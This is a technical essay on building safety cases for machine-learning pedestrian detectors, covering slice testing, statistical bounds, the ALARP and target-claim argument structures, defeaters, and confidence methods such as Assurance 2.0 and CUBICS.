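The second condition explains most of the improvement. Of the 1,000 images, 634 have a risk score of zero, so they can't count as critical failures even if the detector misses everyone in them. A random sample of 200 would contain about 73 images from the risk slices, which caps its expected score at about 37%. Random sampling scored 34.0%, or 68 images, so the detector missed somebody in roughly 93% of the risk-slice images sampled.

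The selected set had no such cap, because all 200 of its images came from risk slices, and 197 of them (98.5%) contained a miss. A random choice of 200 from the 366 risk images would probably have scored about 93%. Leaving out images outside the risk slices, which could not count, therefore accounts for about 59 of the 64.5 percentage points gained, and ranking the rest accounts for only 5 or 6.

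Even those few points are hard to interpret, because the detector was very weak. It missed 95.5% of pedestrians in the random set, 94.7% in a set chosen by simple hand-written rules and 87.3% in the risk-based set, so almost every image with people in it contained a failure. The images that Hüger's rules marked as showing small people had about 13 pedestrians each. A much better detector, with an independent 30% chance of missing each person, would still miss at least one in about 99% of these images, so the measure cannot distinguish the two detectors.

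The detector also missed a smaller share of people in the risk-based set than in the random one, so the experiment gives no evidence that the chosen conditions are harder. Hüger calls the risk-based set "substantially harder" but also explains that it contains more pedestrians and more images in which the detector found someone.

Another difficulty is that the rules for occlusion, small people and crowds use the output of the detector being tested. If the detector finds nobody in a crowded street, the image gets none of these three labels. Unless the image is also dark, blurred or full of glare, it scores zero and the failure doesn't count as critical, so the audit most easily overlooks the worst failures. A second, stronger detector or a sample labelled by hand would largely solve this. Hüger acknowledges that the labels depend on the detector, and says the figures measure what the audit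 yields rather than the detector's robustness.

### Reporting what the test did not cover

Only two of the 1,000 images showed night scenes, and no method of selection could have produced more. RISC's last step, which is its more useful part, requires the engineers to publish the result anyway and to state that the evidence on night is weak. Hüger does this for both night and glare, and leaves both out of the table of results by slice.

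This modest rule exposes a gap that none of the miss rates would have revealed. In a safety case that covered only the 200 selected images, the developers could truthfully report that the images included the highest-scoring conditions, such as night. The coverage statement lets an assessor see that "night" means two photographs, and it shows the developers what to collect next.

RISC does not say how many images a slice needs to count as covered. Hüger suggests quotas for each slice as future work, and a simple calculation can help set them.

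### How many people a slice needs

Suppose the detector finds all *n* people in a slice. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

| People tested, none missed | Upper 95% bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
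| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A detector that misses a quarter of a group can still detect all 10 people in a test sample. The invented detector's safety case limits the miss rate to 5% in every slice, and supporting that limit requires testing at least 59 people per slice without a miss. Even a perfect result on RISC's two night scenes would have left an upper bound of 78% on the failure rate. The same formula can bound a detector's overall failure rate or quantify the uncertainty separately for each driving situation.

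The bound applies only to independent cases. If 100 images show 10 people in 10 nearly identical frames each, the bound is closer to 26% than to 3%. SMIRK's slice of females has 67,569 images of one simulated woman at many distances and angles. That is plenty for learning how the system handles her, but it is a sample of one for how the system handles women in general. In the braking tests, the car avoided the construction worker in all four scenarios that included him, which leaves a bound of 53%.

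A good detector is also likely to fail a test that allows no misses. If its true miss rate on a slice is 2%, it has only a 30% chance of finding all 59 people. With 311 people, the developers could allow up to nine misses and still show that the miss rate is below 5%, and the same detector would pass about 90% of the time.

### False alarms when there are many slices

Testing more slices produces more false alarms on average. *Context-Aware Testing* (2024) gives the usual formula for the probability of at least one false alarm in *m* independent tests, 1 − (1 − *α*)<sup>*m*</sup>, where *α* is the probability of a false alarm in each test. At the customary *α* of 5%, this is 34% for eight slices and over 99.9% for the 162 slices in the safe.trAIn experiments. On average, about eight of those 162 would look weak even if the detector were equally good on all of them. Real slices overlap, which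 changes the exact probabilities but not the expected number of false alarms.

Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test. *meval*, a set of statistical tools for medical imaging from Fraunhofer MEVIS, uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With 162 slices, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/162, or about 0.0003, the next smallest at most 0.05/161, and so on until one misses its threshold.

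Correcting for the number of slices tested also makes real weaknesses harder to detect. Suppose the invented detector misses 2% of people on average and 6% of those in a slice of 200. Eight misses in that slice would be significant at the 5% level, and the chance of seeing at least that many is 92%. Correcting for 162 slices raises the threshold to 13 misses and lowers the chance of reaching it to 42%. A weakness that breaks the developers' own limit would then go unreported more often than not. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) warn in *meval* that comparing every pair of subgroups would often give no significant result despite real differences.

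They reduce the number of tests by comparing each subgroup only with its opposite, such as young women with older people who are not women. This can mislead. For example, a developer who compares people in dark coats at dusk with people in other clothes by day may find a large difference that comes entirely from the light.

Another approach is to search one part of the data for slices that look weak and test only those on the rest, which leaves fewer tests to correct for. *SubROC* (2025) does this with the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported slices, however much the slices overlap. The drawback is that the search and the tests each have less data.

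*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) measured the downside of such caution. Its procedure, JANUS, looks for properties of a question that make a language model more likely to answer wrongly. It shuffles the labels for each property to see how large a difference chance can produce, then checks the remaining properties on fresh questions, where the difference must be at least 10 percentage points.

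In a test built so that questions needing more steps were harder, the model got 65% of the long questions wrong and 7.5% of the others, and JANUS confirmed the pattern. It confirmed no weaknesses on samples from two public benchmarks. Repantis and colleagues then simulated tests of the same size, 115 to 160 questions, and planted one real weakness in each. JANUS confirmed a difference of 15 percentage points in fewer than 10% of the simulations, and the difference had to be at least 36 points to be found 80% of the time. They conclude that finding nothing on the benchmark samples does not rule out moderate weaknesses. The same limit would apply to a pedestrian detector tested on only a hundred or so people.

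### Making the slice prove itself

The conflict between false alarms and missed weaknesses arises because these tests treat a slice as fine until there is evidence otherwise, so almost every slice passes when there is little data. A safety case needs to treat a slice as weak until its upper bound falls below the limit. A slice with two images would then correctly fail.

This also removes the need for a correction when the developers claim that every slice on their list is below 5%. If a slice is really at or above that limit, it has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test, so the chance that all the slices pass is also at most 5%, whether there are eight or 162.

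The burden now falls on the developers instead of the pedestrians, because an adequate detector can fail by chance. With 311 people per slice, a detector that misses 2% everywhere has about a 90% chance of passing each test but only a 43% chance of passing eight independent tests. To have a 90% chance of passing all eight, the developers need roughly 500 people in each slice. Those who can't find that many can narrow the ODD, combine slices whose differences don't matter for safety, or state the higher bound on the miss rate that their data support. They have to decide which slices to combine before they see the results, because a developer who can merge a failed slice with a larger one can hide almost any weakness.

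## The Fraunhofer IESE proposal: what it takes to claim weaknesses were addressed

When a detector fails the test on one slice, its developers usually retrain it and report that they have addressed the weakness. An assessor could take this to mean that they did everything reasonable, or that the remaining risk is low enough. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) want a safety case to argue these two points separately. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, summarise the structure, which their group had proposed a year earlier:

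- Top claim: The learned component is sufficiently safe.
  - Target claim: The probability of a dangerous failure is below a stated target, at a stated level of confidence.
    - Strategy: argue over specification, testing and operation.
  - ALARP claim: The remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).
    - Strategy: argue over specification, construction, analysis and operation.

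Construction means training the model, and analysis means examining it for possible improvements. ALARP, a principle of British safety regulation, requires people to keep reducing a risk until further reduction would be out of proportion to the benefit (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025, *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*).

### Why the group wants both claims

Developers may do their best to fix a model's weaknesses and still not make it safe enough. The IESE group gives the example of a traffic-sign recogniser that gets one stop sign in 200 wrong. That may be as good as current technology allows, but a car that ignores one stop sign in 200 is not safe.

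Meeting a target may not be enough either, because some targets are easy to meet. Kläs and colleagues imagine a warning device for a small risk that people have always accepted. A warning that often fails is still better than none, so the target would be lenient, and the developers could meet it without making cheap improvements. To claim ALARP, they would have to make those improvements. The ALARP claim also becomes more demanding as technology advances, whereas a fixed list of safety measures goes out of date.

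The group doubts that developers can argue from a list of known insufficiencies, as KI Absicherung and safe.trAIn did, because nobody can show that the list is complete. So it divides the argument by life-cycle phase instead. This makes it easier to check that no stage is missing, but a team can go through every phase and still overlook a weakness.

The IESE structure also differs from AMLAS, the process that SMIRK followed. *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) explains that AMLAS divides a claim of sufficient safety into claims about, for example, sufficiently good training data and a sufficiently correct model. How good the data must be depends on how good the model is, so an assessor can't settle either claim separately. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to state explicit criteria for acceptable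 risk in the requirements for the whole system, whereas the IESE structure puts such criteria at the top of the argument about the learned component.

### Where slice search belongs

Searching for weak slices fits the analysis phase and retraining to repair them fits construction, so both support the ALARP claim. Kläs and colleagues say that removing faults helps a component reach its target but is not evidence that it has done so. A team that repairs 20 weak slices has shown diligence, but an assessor can't tell whether the detector began with 21 weak slices or 200. Only a test of the finished detector can support the target claim.

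That test needs data the developers have not used to build or improve the model. If they search their final test set for weak slices and retrain in response, that set becomes analysis data, and they need a new test set for the target claim. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction for flaws in a data set, such as wrong labels. Analysis finds flaws so the team can correct them, while testing estimates how many remain.

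### What 30,000 tests without a failure leave open

Suppose the target is at most one failure in 10,000 encounters, at 95% confidence. As in the calculation for a single slice, *n* independent tests without a failure are enough when 0.9999<sup>*n*</sup> falls to 5%:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

About 30,000 tests without a failure therefore support the target claim. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako et al., 2020) distinguishes this kind of confidence from a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the bound. That probability would also depend on what the developers had reason to believe before the test.

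The calculation assumes that the detector does not change and that the tests resemble real operation. Zhao and colleagues treat a thoroughly retrained component as a change that can alter the failure rate. So a developer who repairs a weak slice after 29,000 successful tests can't just run the remaining 956.

Even a perfect result is weak evidence about performance on small slices. The table shows how high a detector's failure rate on one slice could be if its overall failure rate were 1 in 10,000 and all its failures were in that slice.

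| Slice's share of encounters | Expected number among 29,956 tests | Possible failure rate in the slice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | about 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% | about 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.01% | about 3 | every time |

The last two rows would violate the 5% limit in Goal 3 of the invented safety case. The target claim can therefore be true even if the model has a serious weak slice, and the ALARP claim is only that the developers made a reasonable effort to find it. To close this gap, they would have to add a target for each slice they care about and have enough test cases in each.

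Kläs and colleagues work through a more realistic example that allows some test failures. A car must recognise stop signs, and the probability of a dangerous miss must be below 0.002, at 99.99% confidence. With 100,000 test images of stop signs, the network may miss at most 148. They then add other influences one at a time, so each row of the table includes those above it.

| Added to the calculation | Highest acceptable upper bound from the test |
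|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0020 |
| A 0.0005 chance that the car is outside its specified conditions | 0.0015 |
| A monitor that catches at least 30% of dangerous misses | 0.0021 |
| A GPS check that the car is still in Germany | 0.0025 |
| Wrong labels on 0.1% of the images | 0.0015 |

Wrong labels on 0.1% of the images would, on their own, reduce the permitted misses from 148 to 63, because Kläs and colleagues cautiously assume that every wrong label hides a dangerous miss. They think most projects cannot realistically clean their data until such errors no longer matter, so they include the errors in the calculation.

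The 148 permitted misses could still all fall on one small slice, such as signs partly covered by snow.

Many learned components could not meet a strict failure-rate target. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) notes that the highest safety integrity level allows between 1 failure in 10,000 demands and 1 in 100,000, while common classification models get between 1 case in 10 and 1 in 1,000 wrong. Adler and Klaes want developers to show first that conventional software could not do the job, and that the rest of the system limits the consequences of the model's errors as far as practicable.

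### An argument for "addressed"

A safety case could divide the claim that developers addressed their findings like this:

- Goal: The developers addressed every weak slice that the search found.
  - Goal: They recorded every finding, with a decision and the reasons for it.
    - Evidence: the log of findings.
  - Goal: Every repair works on people and places that the developers used for neither the search nor the repair.
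    - Evidence: a comparison of the old and new networks on fresh data.
  - Goal: The repairs caused no new weakness that the search can find.
    - Evidence: a complete new search on the changed network.
  - Goal: The remaining risk, including that from accepted findings, is tolerable.
    - Evidence: a new risk calculation for the changed network.

The log should include findings that the team dismissed or decided not to repair, since an assessor may disagree with those decisions. It should also identify the network and data behind each result. Jöckel and colleagues built pyAC, a tool that supports such records in the notebooks data scientists already use. Each piece of evidence comes with the model and data versions, a justification of the method and a conclusion about the claim. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) observes that current practice rarely captures how newly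 discovered failure modes change what a safety case must cover.

Decisions about a finding should take into account the consequences of errors as well as their rates. Di Francesco and colleagues examined a network that detects flaws in X-ray images of welds. On 246 test images, it passed 7 of 45 porous welds (16%) as sound, but only 2 of 64 cracked ones (3%). In their example, a failure from an unrepaired crack costs five times as much as one from porosity. Going by the raw counts, the expected failure cost per weld is therefore about the same for both, even though someone comparing only miss rates would fix the weakness on porosity first.

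The network recognised all 60 welds in the most dangerous category, lack of penetration, where the molten metal does not reach through the joint. Its true miss rate there could still be almost 5%, and a failure from this defect costs twice as much as one from a crack. This category could therefore carry the highest risk, even with no recorded misses. Di Francesco and colleagues add that retraining can change which option has the lowest risk, so the developers should review earlier decisions after each repair.

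They also need to add up the risks they accept. Suppose they accept ten findings, each of which causes one failure in 50,000 encounters. Each is well below a target of 1 in 10,000, but if the slices don't overlap, together they cause one failure in 5,000, twice the target rate.

### How a re-test can flatter a repair

The invented detector missed 300 of 1,000 people in dark coats at dusk. Suppose every version of the network misses the same 100 of these people, finds another 100, and has a 25% chance of missing each of the remaining 800. The developers retrain the network without making it any better, then re-test it on the 300 people it had missed. It misses the same 100 again, but only about 50 of the other 200. The developers could report that they had fixed half the failures. But the new network still misses about 300 of the 1,000 people, because it now misses about 150 whom the old one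 found.

Testing all 1,000 people again would reveal this, unless the developers had also retrained the network on images of them. A network can memorise individual images, so the new version might miss 1% of these people but 20% of people it has never seen. It would then pass the retest against the 5% limit despite failing that limit on new people. Neighbouring frames from the same videos would have much the same problem, so fresh data should come from different people, places and days.

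A slice can seem to improve on fresh data without any repair, because a search of many slices will also find some that did badly by chance. If a slice of 200 people has a true miss rate of 2% but shows 10 misses by chance, the expected number among another 200 people is four. Developers should therefore run the old and new networks on the same fresh images. If the old network also does well on them, the original finding may have been a false alarm.

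The test should concentrate on the repaired slice. *Is Parallel Programming Hard, And, If So, What Can You Do* (2017), a programming textbook, calculates that a fault which appears in 10% of runs has a 59% chance of not appearing in five runs, and recommends a targeted test in which the fault appears far more often. If 1% of pedestrians are people in dark coats at dusk, developers would need a general sample of about 31,100 pedestrians to include 311 of them, but could collect just those 311 for a targeted test. They still need the general test, because the repair may have made the model worse on another group.

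Repeated attempts also raise the chance of passing a test, even when the repairs don't work. Littlewood and Wright (1997) explain in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* that developers of such software commonly have to remove every known fault, so a failure during the final test leads to a repair and another test. Suppose no repair works and the detector's failure rate stays at 1 in 10,000. The detector has a 5% chance of passing each test of 29,956 cases, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten, even if every test uses fresh data. A safety case should therefore report the failed attempts along with the successful one.

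The same concern applies to an outside assessor's test. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, warn that a learned system could memorise a fixed catalogue of tests, such as detecting a black cylinder of a prescribed kind. They suggest that the certification authority create representative data sets the developers have not seen.

### When to stop searching

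The IESE group saw no reliable way to set thresholds in advance for most measures in construction and analysis. It proposes that developers instead track what each measure achieves relative to the effort it takes, and stop when the improvements level off. For a slice search, that means recording the findings from each round.

Suppose a team finds eight weak slices in the first week, then four, two and one. If the number keeps halving, only about one more remains to be found. Whether it is reasonable to stop depends on how many pedestrians the recent findings affect. Another week would probably achieve little if the last slice affected one pedestrian in a million, but if it affected one in a hundred, continuing may be worthwhile even at one finding a week.

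The same figures could also mean that the team has found nearly everything its method can reveal. If the metadata contain no clothing labels, the yield will fall towards zero however many weaknesses involve clothing. The team can check this by changing the method. If it labels clothing by hand and finds seven new weak slices in a week, the earlier decline reflected the limits of the labels. If new labels, new images and a different analyst all produce little, the falling yield is much better evidence that few weaknesses remain to be found in the detector. The team can also plant known weaknesses. If the search still misses many of them, it has stopped too early or needs a better method.

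Zhao and colleagues similarly consider trends in how often human drivers take over from self-driving cars to be useful for planning, but not suitable as a basis for safety claims. A falling yield can help a team decide what to work on next, but using it to estimate how many weaknesses remain is extrapolation.

When developers can stop searching also depends on the target claim. If the detector has not met its target, finding few new weaknesses does not make it acceptable, and the developers must try a different measure, narrow the ODD or abandon the use. If it has met the target but the search still turns up serious weaknesses that take little effort to repair, the ALARP claim requires them to continue. The group leaves open whether a company should pursue a product whose target would take more investment to meet than is reasonably practicable.

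### Objections and later work

The group anticipated an objection to each claim. Engineers don't yet know enough about which combinations of measures work best to show easily that a risk is as low as practicable, and there is too little practical experience behind the numerical targets. The group would answer both objections by collecting data during operation. Adler and Klaes propose checking whether individual claims and assumptions hold in use by attaching safety performance indicators to them. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* describes a related approach in which every violation of an indicator refutes the claim attached to it.

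Locherer and colleagues give the example of an indicator that responds when a detector misses people in more than five successive frames. Such an indicator could reveal a weak slice that every earlier search overlooked. But a detector's output does not include the people it misses, so the indicator needs another source of information, such as lidar or a later review of the recordings. It would also reveal some weaknesses only after people had been exposed to them.

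Adler and Klaes presented the structure to representatives of industry, accident insurers and standards bodies. One concern raised in the discussion was that different auditors might reach different verdicts on the same safety case. Few people know both safety engineering and data science well enough to judge a safety case, and a checklist can be faster and cheaper. Inconsistent verdicts are most of a concern for the ALARP claim, because two competent auditors can accept the same log of findings and still disagree about what is reasonable.

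The IESE researchers have since worked on combining their structure with AMLAS and other approaches in a project called LOPAAS, according to their article for KAN. But in 2025 Wolny and colleagues, who include one of the original proposers, reported that researchers still disagreed about which structure to use and that no detailed safety case for AI in machinery was available. They plan to develop an open reference example, and a community of engineers and researchers would collect counterarguments and replies.

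## Confidence arguments and defeaters: stating the doubts about a search

Developers can also write counterarguments, which safety engineers call defeaters, into the safety case before an assessor raises them. A defeater gives a reason why a claim, its evidence or the step between them could be wrong. After a search that found no weak slices, an assessor can use a list of defeaters to see which doubts the result does not resolve. Researchers disagree about how much confidence developers gain by removing defeaters, and about whether to express that confidence as a number.

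### A separate argument about the evidence

In 2011, Hawkins and colleagues proposed dividing a safety case into two connected arguments, an idea summarised in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024). The main argument gives reasons why the system is safe, and the confidence argument gives reasons for believing the main one. The two connect at assurance claim points, which engineers draw as shaded rectangles on the links of a GSN diagram. This separation keeps the main argument short enough to follow while keeping the details available to anyone who wants to check them.

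In the invented safety case, Goal 3 claims that the detector's miss rate exceeds 5% on no slice, and the evidence is the report of the slice search. A claim point on the link between them could lead to this argument:

- Confidence claim: The search report is good enough to support Goal 3.
  - Sub-claim: The report is correct.
    - Evidence: a check of the labels by hand.
  - Sub-claim: The search would probably have found a slice above 5%.
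    - Evidence: tests with planted weaknesses, and the number of people in each slice.

The original tree covered all this with one assumption, that the metadata include every property the errors depend on. The confidence argument replaces that assumption with claims that need support.

Burton and others applied the idea to performance evidence for machine learning in 2019. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, shows why such evidence needs an argument of its own. The acceptance criterion concerns the share of real operation in which the detector behaves as required:

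share = Σ *P(i)* over the inputs it handles correctly / Σ *P(i)* over all inputs

Here *P(i)* is the probability of meeting input *i* on the road, and both sums cover only inputs that satisfy the assumptions about the system's surroundings. In a test, developers count failures, which treats every test image as equally likely. Burton says that nobody can characterise *P* perfectly for a task as complex as automated driving, so a measured failure rate is only an approximation. He adds that a lower target rate requires a more exact estimate.

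### Confidence as the removal of doubts

In 2013, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, proposed building the whole confidence argument from doubts. In their view, developers are justified in making a claim only to the extent that they have eliminated the reasons for doubting it. The idea goes back to the philosopher Francis Bacon, and the method is now known as eliminative argumentation. It has three kinds of defeater, which the researchers illustrate with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird:

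- A *rebutting* defeater is a counterexample to the claim: Tweety is a penguin.
- An *undermining* defeater casts doubt on the evidence: Tweety is really a bat.
- An *undercutting* defeater leaves the evidence intact but breaks the step to the conclusion: Tweety belongs to a species that flies but is too young to do so.

*Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) applies these to a case much like an empty slice search. An engineer runs a static analysis, which checks a program's code without running it, and finds no errors. The undermining doubts are that the tool can't detect some errors it should, that somebody used it incorrectly, that a reviewer dismissed a real error, or that part of the code was left out. The undercutting doubt is that, even if the engineer removes all of these, the program may still have timing errors or a faulty specification, which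 static analysis cannot detect however carefully the engineer runs it.

The researchers express confidence as the number of doubts removed out of the number raised, written *i*|*n*. They stress that this is neither a fraction nor a probability. Their example is the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous, supported by a design review and by logs that show no user errors. They raise six doubts and remove four, so their confidence is 4|6. The remaining doubts are that the test users were not typical and that the conditions of use were not typical.

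### One claim and five doubts

Suppose the developers of the invented detector retrain it and search again. They use labels for nine dimensions with two attributes each, combine up to two attributes, and find no slice above 5% among 100,000 new pedestrians. They want to claim that no unacceptable weak slice remains. The doubts look like this:

- Claim: Within the ODD, no slice has a miss rate above 5%.
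  - Rebutting defeater: unless the search finds such a slice.
    - Evidence: the search report, with an empty list.
      - Undermining defeater: but some of the labels are wrong.
      - Undercutting defeater: unless a weakness appears only when three or more attributes combine.
      - Undercutting defeater: unless some slices contain too few people to judge.
      - Undercutting defeater: unless the errors depend on a property outside the nine dimensions.
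      - Undercutting defeater: unless the test data differ from the streets where the car will drive.

Goodenough and colleagues count only the most specific doubts, so the total is five.

The developers can remove the doubt about wrong labels by checking a random sample by hand, but a small slice needs a large sample. If they check 300 people labelled as outside the dark-coat slice and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of these labels are wrong. But 1% of the 99,000 people outside the slice is 990 people, almost as many as the slice contains, and they could be the people the detector misses. Checking about 3,000 labels without finding an error would lower this upper limit to about 99 people. For properties that people can see clearly, this takes only labelling time. It is harder for properties on which labellers disagree, such as the age of a distant figure.

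The doubt about deep combinations is the only one that developers could remove completely, though only for the chosen dimensions. Nine dimensions with two attributes each divide pedestrians into 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 groups whose members share all nine attributes. Each of the 19,682 possible slices is one of these groups or several combined, so its miss rate can't be higher than that of its worst group. If the developers show that the miss rate is below 5% in all 512 groups, they have shown it for every slice.

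That takes a lot of data, which raises the doubt about sample size. With the minimum of 59 people per group and no misses allowed, the test needs 30,208 people, and a detector that misses 2% of people in every group would rarely pass. With 311 people per group and up to nine misses allowed in each, the test needs about 159,000 people, and the same detector would still fail in about 50 of the 512 groups by chance.

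Real pedestrians are not spread evenly across combinations of attributes either. If each of the nine dimensions has an attribute that a tenth of people share, and these attributes are independent, one person in a billion has all nine. Developers can therefore remove the doubt about sample size for common groups but not for the rarest. They can exclude rare groups from the claim, or they can fill them with synthetic images and show that those images resemble real ones.

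For a missing dimension, the best evidence comes from methods that do not use the labels. The original detector missed 2,000 people, 300 of them in dark coats at dusk. In a random sample of 100 misses, about 15 would show such a person, although they make up only 1% of pedestrians. An attentive analyst would probably notice this without any clothing labels. If the detector missed only 6% of the group, about three of the 100 would show one, which is easy to overlook. Developers can therefore reduce this doubt for severe weaknesses but can't remove it. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe the surroundings of such systems as an open context, which nobody can specify completely and which includes "previously unknown or even unknowable conditions".

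The doubt about operation is partly easier to address for a claim about slices than for one about the average. If dark coats become more common, the average miss rate rises, but the rate among people in dark coats stays the same. However, the miss rate within a slice can still change if the slice mixes easy and hard cases. The original detector missed 4.5% of people at dusk, just within the limit, when a tenth of them wore dark coats. In a town where half of them do, it would miss almost 16%. Rueß and Burton point out that operating conditions can also shift over time. Developers can compare their test data with recordings from the road, but no test before release can remove the doubt about later shifts.

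At best, then, the developers could remove the doubts about labels, depth and sample size, which would give them a confidence of 3|5. More money could reduce the other two doubts but not remove them.

### Assurance 2.0 and open doubts

Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, gives no partial credit for 3|5. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes a three-way verdict that marks each claim as true, false or unsupported. A claim is unsupported if a doubt about it has not been investigated or turns out to be justified. Every claim that depends on an unsupported claim becomes unsupported too, up to the top of the safety case. In the invented detector's safety case, the claim about weak slices would therefore be unsupported, and so would the claim that the detector is acceptably safe.

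The developers can then refute the doubt with a counterargument, change the safety case or the system, or accept the doubt as a residual risk. To accept it, they must justify in writing that the risk is tolerable, given its likelihood and impact. This is hard for a missing dimension, because nobody knows what the missing property is or how many people share it. The test of the average helps a little, since it limits how many people an unknown weakness can affect.

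Rueß and Burton suggest, as a general principle for such decisions, that developers should be as certain as reasonably possible. They model the principle on ALARP, which applies to risk rather than doubt. Like ALARP, it leaves assessors room to disagree.

Changing the safety case may only mean narrowing the claim to these nine dimensions and to people like those in the test. The doubts about missing dimensions and about operation would then count against the inference from this narrow claim to safety in town traffic, rather than against the claim itself.

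To address doubts about operation, the developers can keep collecting evidence after release. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which extends the method to general-purpose AI, uses the term "contextual doubts" for doubts about surroundings that developers cannot control. It suggests monitoring the safety case during operation as one way to manage them.

Bloomfield and colleagues also ask developers to judge how well the evidence discriminates between the claim and its opposite. One measure they recommend is the logarithm of this ratio:

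probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if the claim is false

When a slice search finds nothing, the probability in the numerator is 1 if the search never raises false alarms, and the probability in the denominator is 1 minus the search's sensitivity. A sensitivity of 0.95 gives a ratio of 20, and a sensitivity of 0.36 gives about 1.6. A sensitivity of zero gives a ratio of 1, whose logarithm is zero, which under their rules leaves the claim unsupported.

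Supporters of defeaters also disagree about how much confidence removing a doubt should add. Diemert and colleagues describe two views. In the deductive view, removing a doubt only restores the confidence the argument had before anyone raised it. In the defeasible view, finding and resolving the doubt adds some confidence beyond that. For a slice search, the extra confidence probably comes from the new evidence. A team that checked 3,000 labels knows more than one that never questioned them, but it would know just as much if it had checked the labels without writing down a doubt first.

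### CUBICS: an uncertainty for each situation

Assurance 2.0 and eliminative argumentation both leave open how to express doubts that shrink gradually as data accumulate. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, August 2026), published as part of the Safe AI Engineering project, proposes a method for this. The method divides the operational design domain (ODD) into situations, such as rain at night, and records the detector's performance in each as an opinion in subjective logic, made up of belief, disbelief and uncertainty.

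If the detector has found *h* people and missed *m* in a situation, the opinion is:

- belief = *h* / (*h* + *m* + 2)
- disbelief = *m* / (*h* + *m* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (*h* + *m* + 2)

The 2 is the prior weight, which determines how much evidence it takes to reduce the uncertainty. With no observations, the uncertainty is 1. Two observations reduce it to 2/4 = 0.5, and 98 reduce it to 2/100 = 0.02. The method estimates the detection rate by adding a share of the uncertainty, half by default, to the belief.

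The uncertainty figure measures only how much evidence there is, so an uncertainty of 0.02 does not mean that the estimate is within 2 percentage points of the truth. If the detector found 49 of 98 people, the uncertainty is 0.02, but the usual 95% interval for its detection rate runs from about 40% to 60%. If it found all 98, the uncertainty is the same and the miss rate could still be 3%. A safety case that sets a limit on the miss rate therefore also needs an upper bound on that rate.

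The researchers first tested the method on a simulated detector in eight situations, covering every combination of rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night. Over 5,000 simulated observations, the estimates approached the true failure rates, with the most uncertainty remaining for rare situations. Each situation had a fixed failure rate and was always identified correctly, so the simulation shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold.

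They then applied it to a real detector, YOLOv12-Large, on images from BDD100K. The table shows some of the results for people.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Uncertainty | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.0001 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.0005 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.0053 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.0833 | 25.0% |

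The overall rate does not show how poor the result in fog was. Herd and colleagues treat the fog result mainly as a gap in the data and recommend more testing or restricted use, but it is stronger evidence of a weakness than their treatment suggests. If the true rate in fog were 65%, the detector would find five or fewer of 22 people only about once in 16,000 tests. This calculation assumes that the 22 cases are independent, but people in the same foggy picture are not.

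The researchers also combined the opinions for each situation into one overall opinion. It had the same estimated rate as the pooled data but about 21 times the uncertainty, because it includes the doubts about rare situations and about how often each situation occurs. That uncertainty is still only 0.0017. The separate opinions are more useful, because a reader who saw only the overall figure would not suspect a problem in fog.

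The researchers moved some of the clear-weather results into other situations to test the effect of wrong labels. They report that the estimates became too optimistic and that the uncertainty rose. But by their formula, the uncertainty must fall in the situation that receives the results, because it now has more observations. If 1% of the clear-weather results, about 42, ended up under fog, the estimated detection rate there would rise from 25% to 50%, and the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030. Because wrong labels can make an estimate less accurate but apparently more certain, developers have to remove the doubt about labels separately, as in the list of five.

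The formula treats all the cases in a situation as equally hard. Herd and colleagues admit that failures may cluster in conditions narrower than the chosen situations, such as dark clothing at night. For the original invented detector, the situation "dusk" would have 10,000 observations, an estimated detection rate of 95.5% and an uncertainty of 0.0002. These figures would not show that the detector misses 30% of the people in dark coats. Narrower situations would help, but each added dimension multiplies their number, and many would have hardly any data. The researchers also concede that the overall figure does not account for conditions that nobody has met or thought of, and that the method gives old observations full weight even if the detector's performance has since changed.

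### What the counts and figures leave out

A count of removed doubts does not include doubts that nobody raised. A team that raises only the doubts about labels and depth, and removes both, can report 2|2, which is total confidence under the definition by Goodenough and colleagues. A more careful team that raises all five doubts and removes three reports 3|5, which looks worse even when its search is better.

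The researchers reply that further doubts are always possible, whatever method developers use, and that every safety case can be revised when new information appears. At some point people decide they have considered enough doubts, and a written list at least lets others review that decision. This is a good defence of the list, but not of using the count to compare two safety cases.

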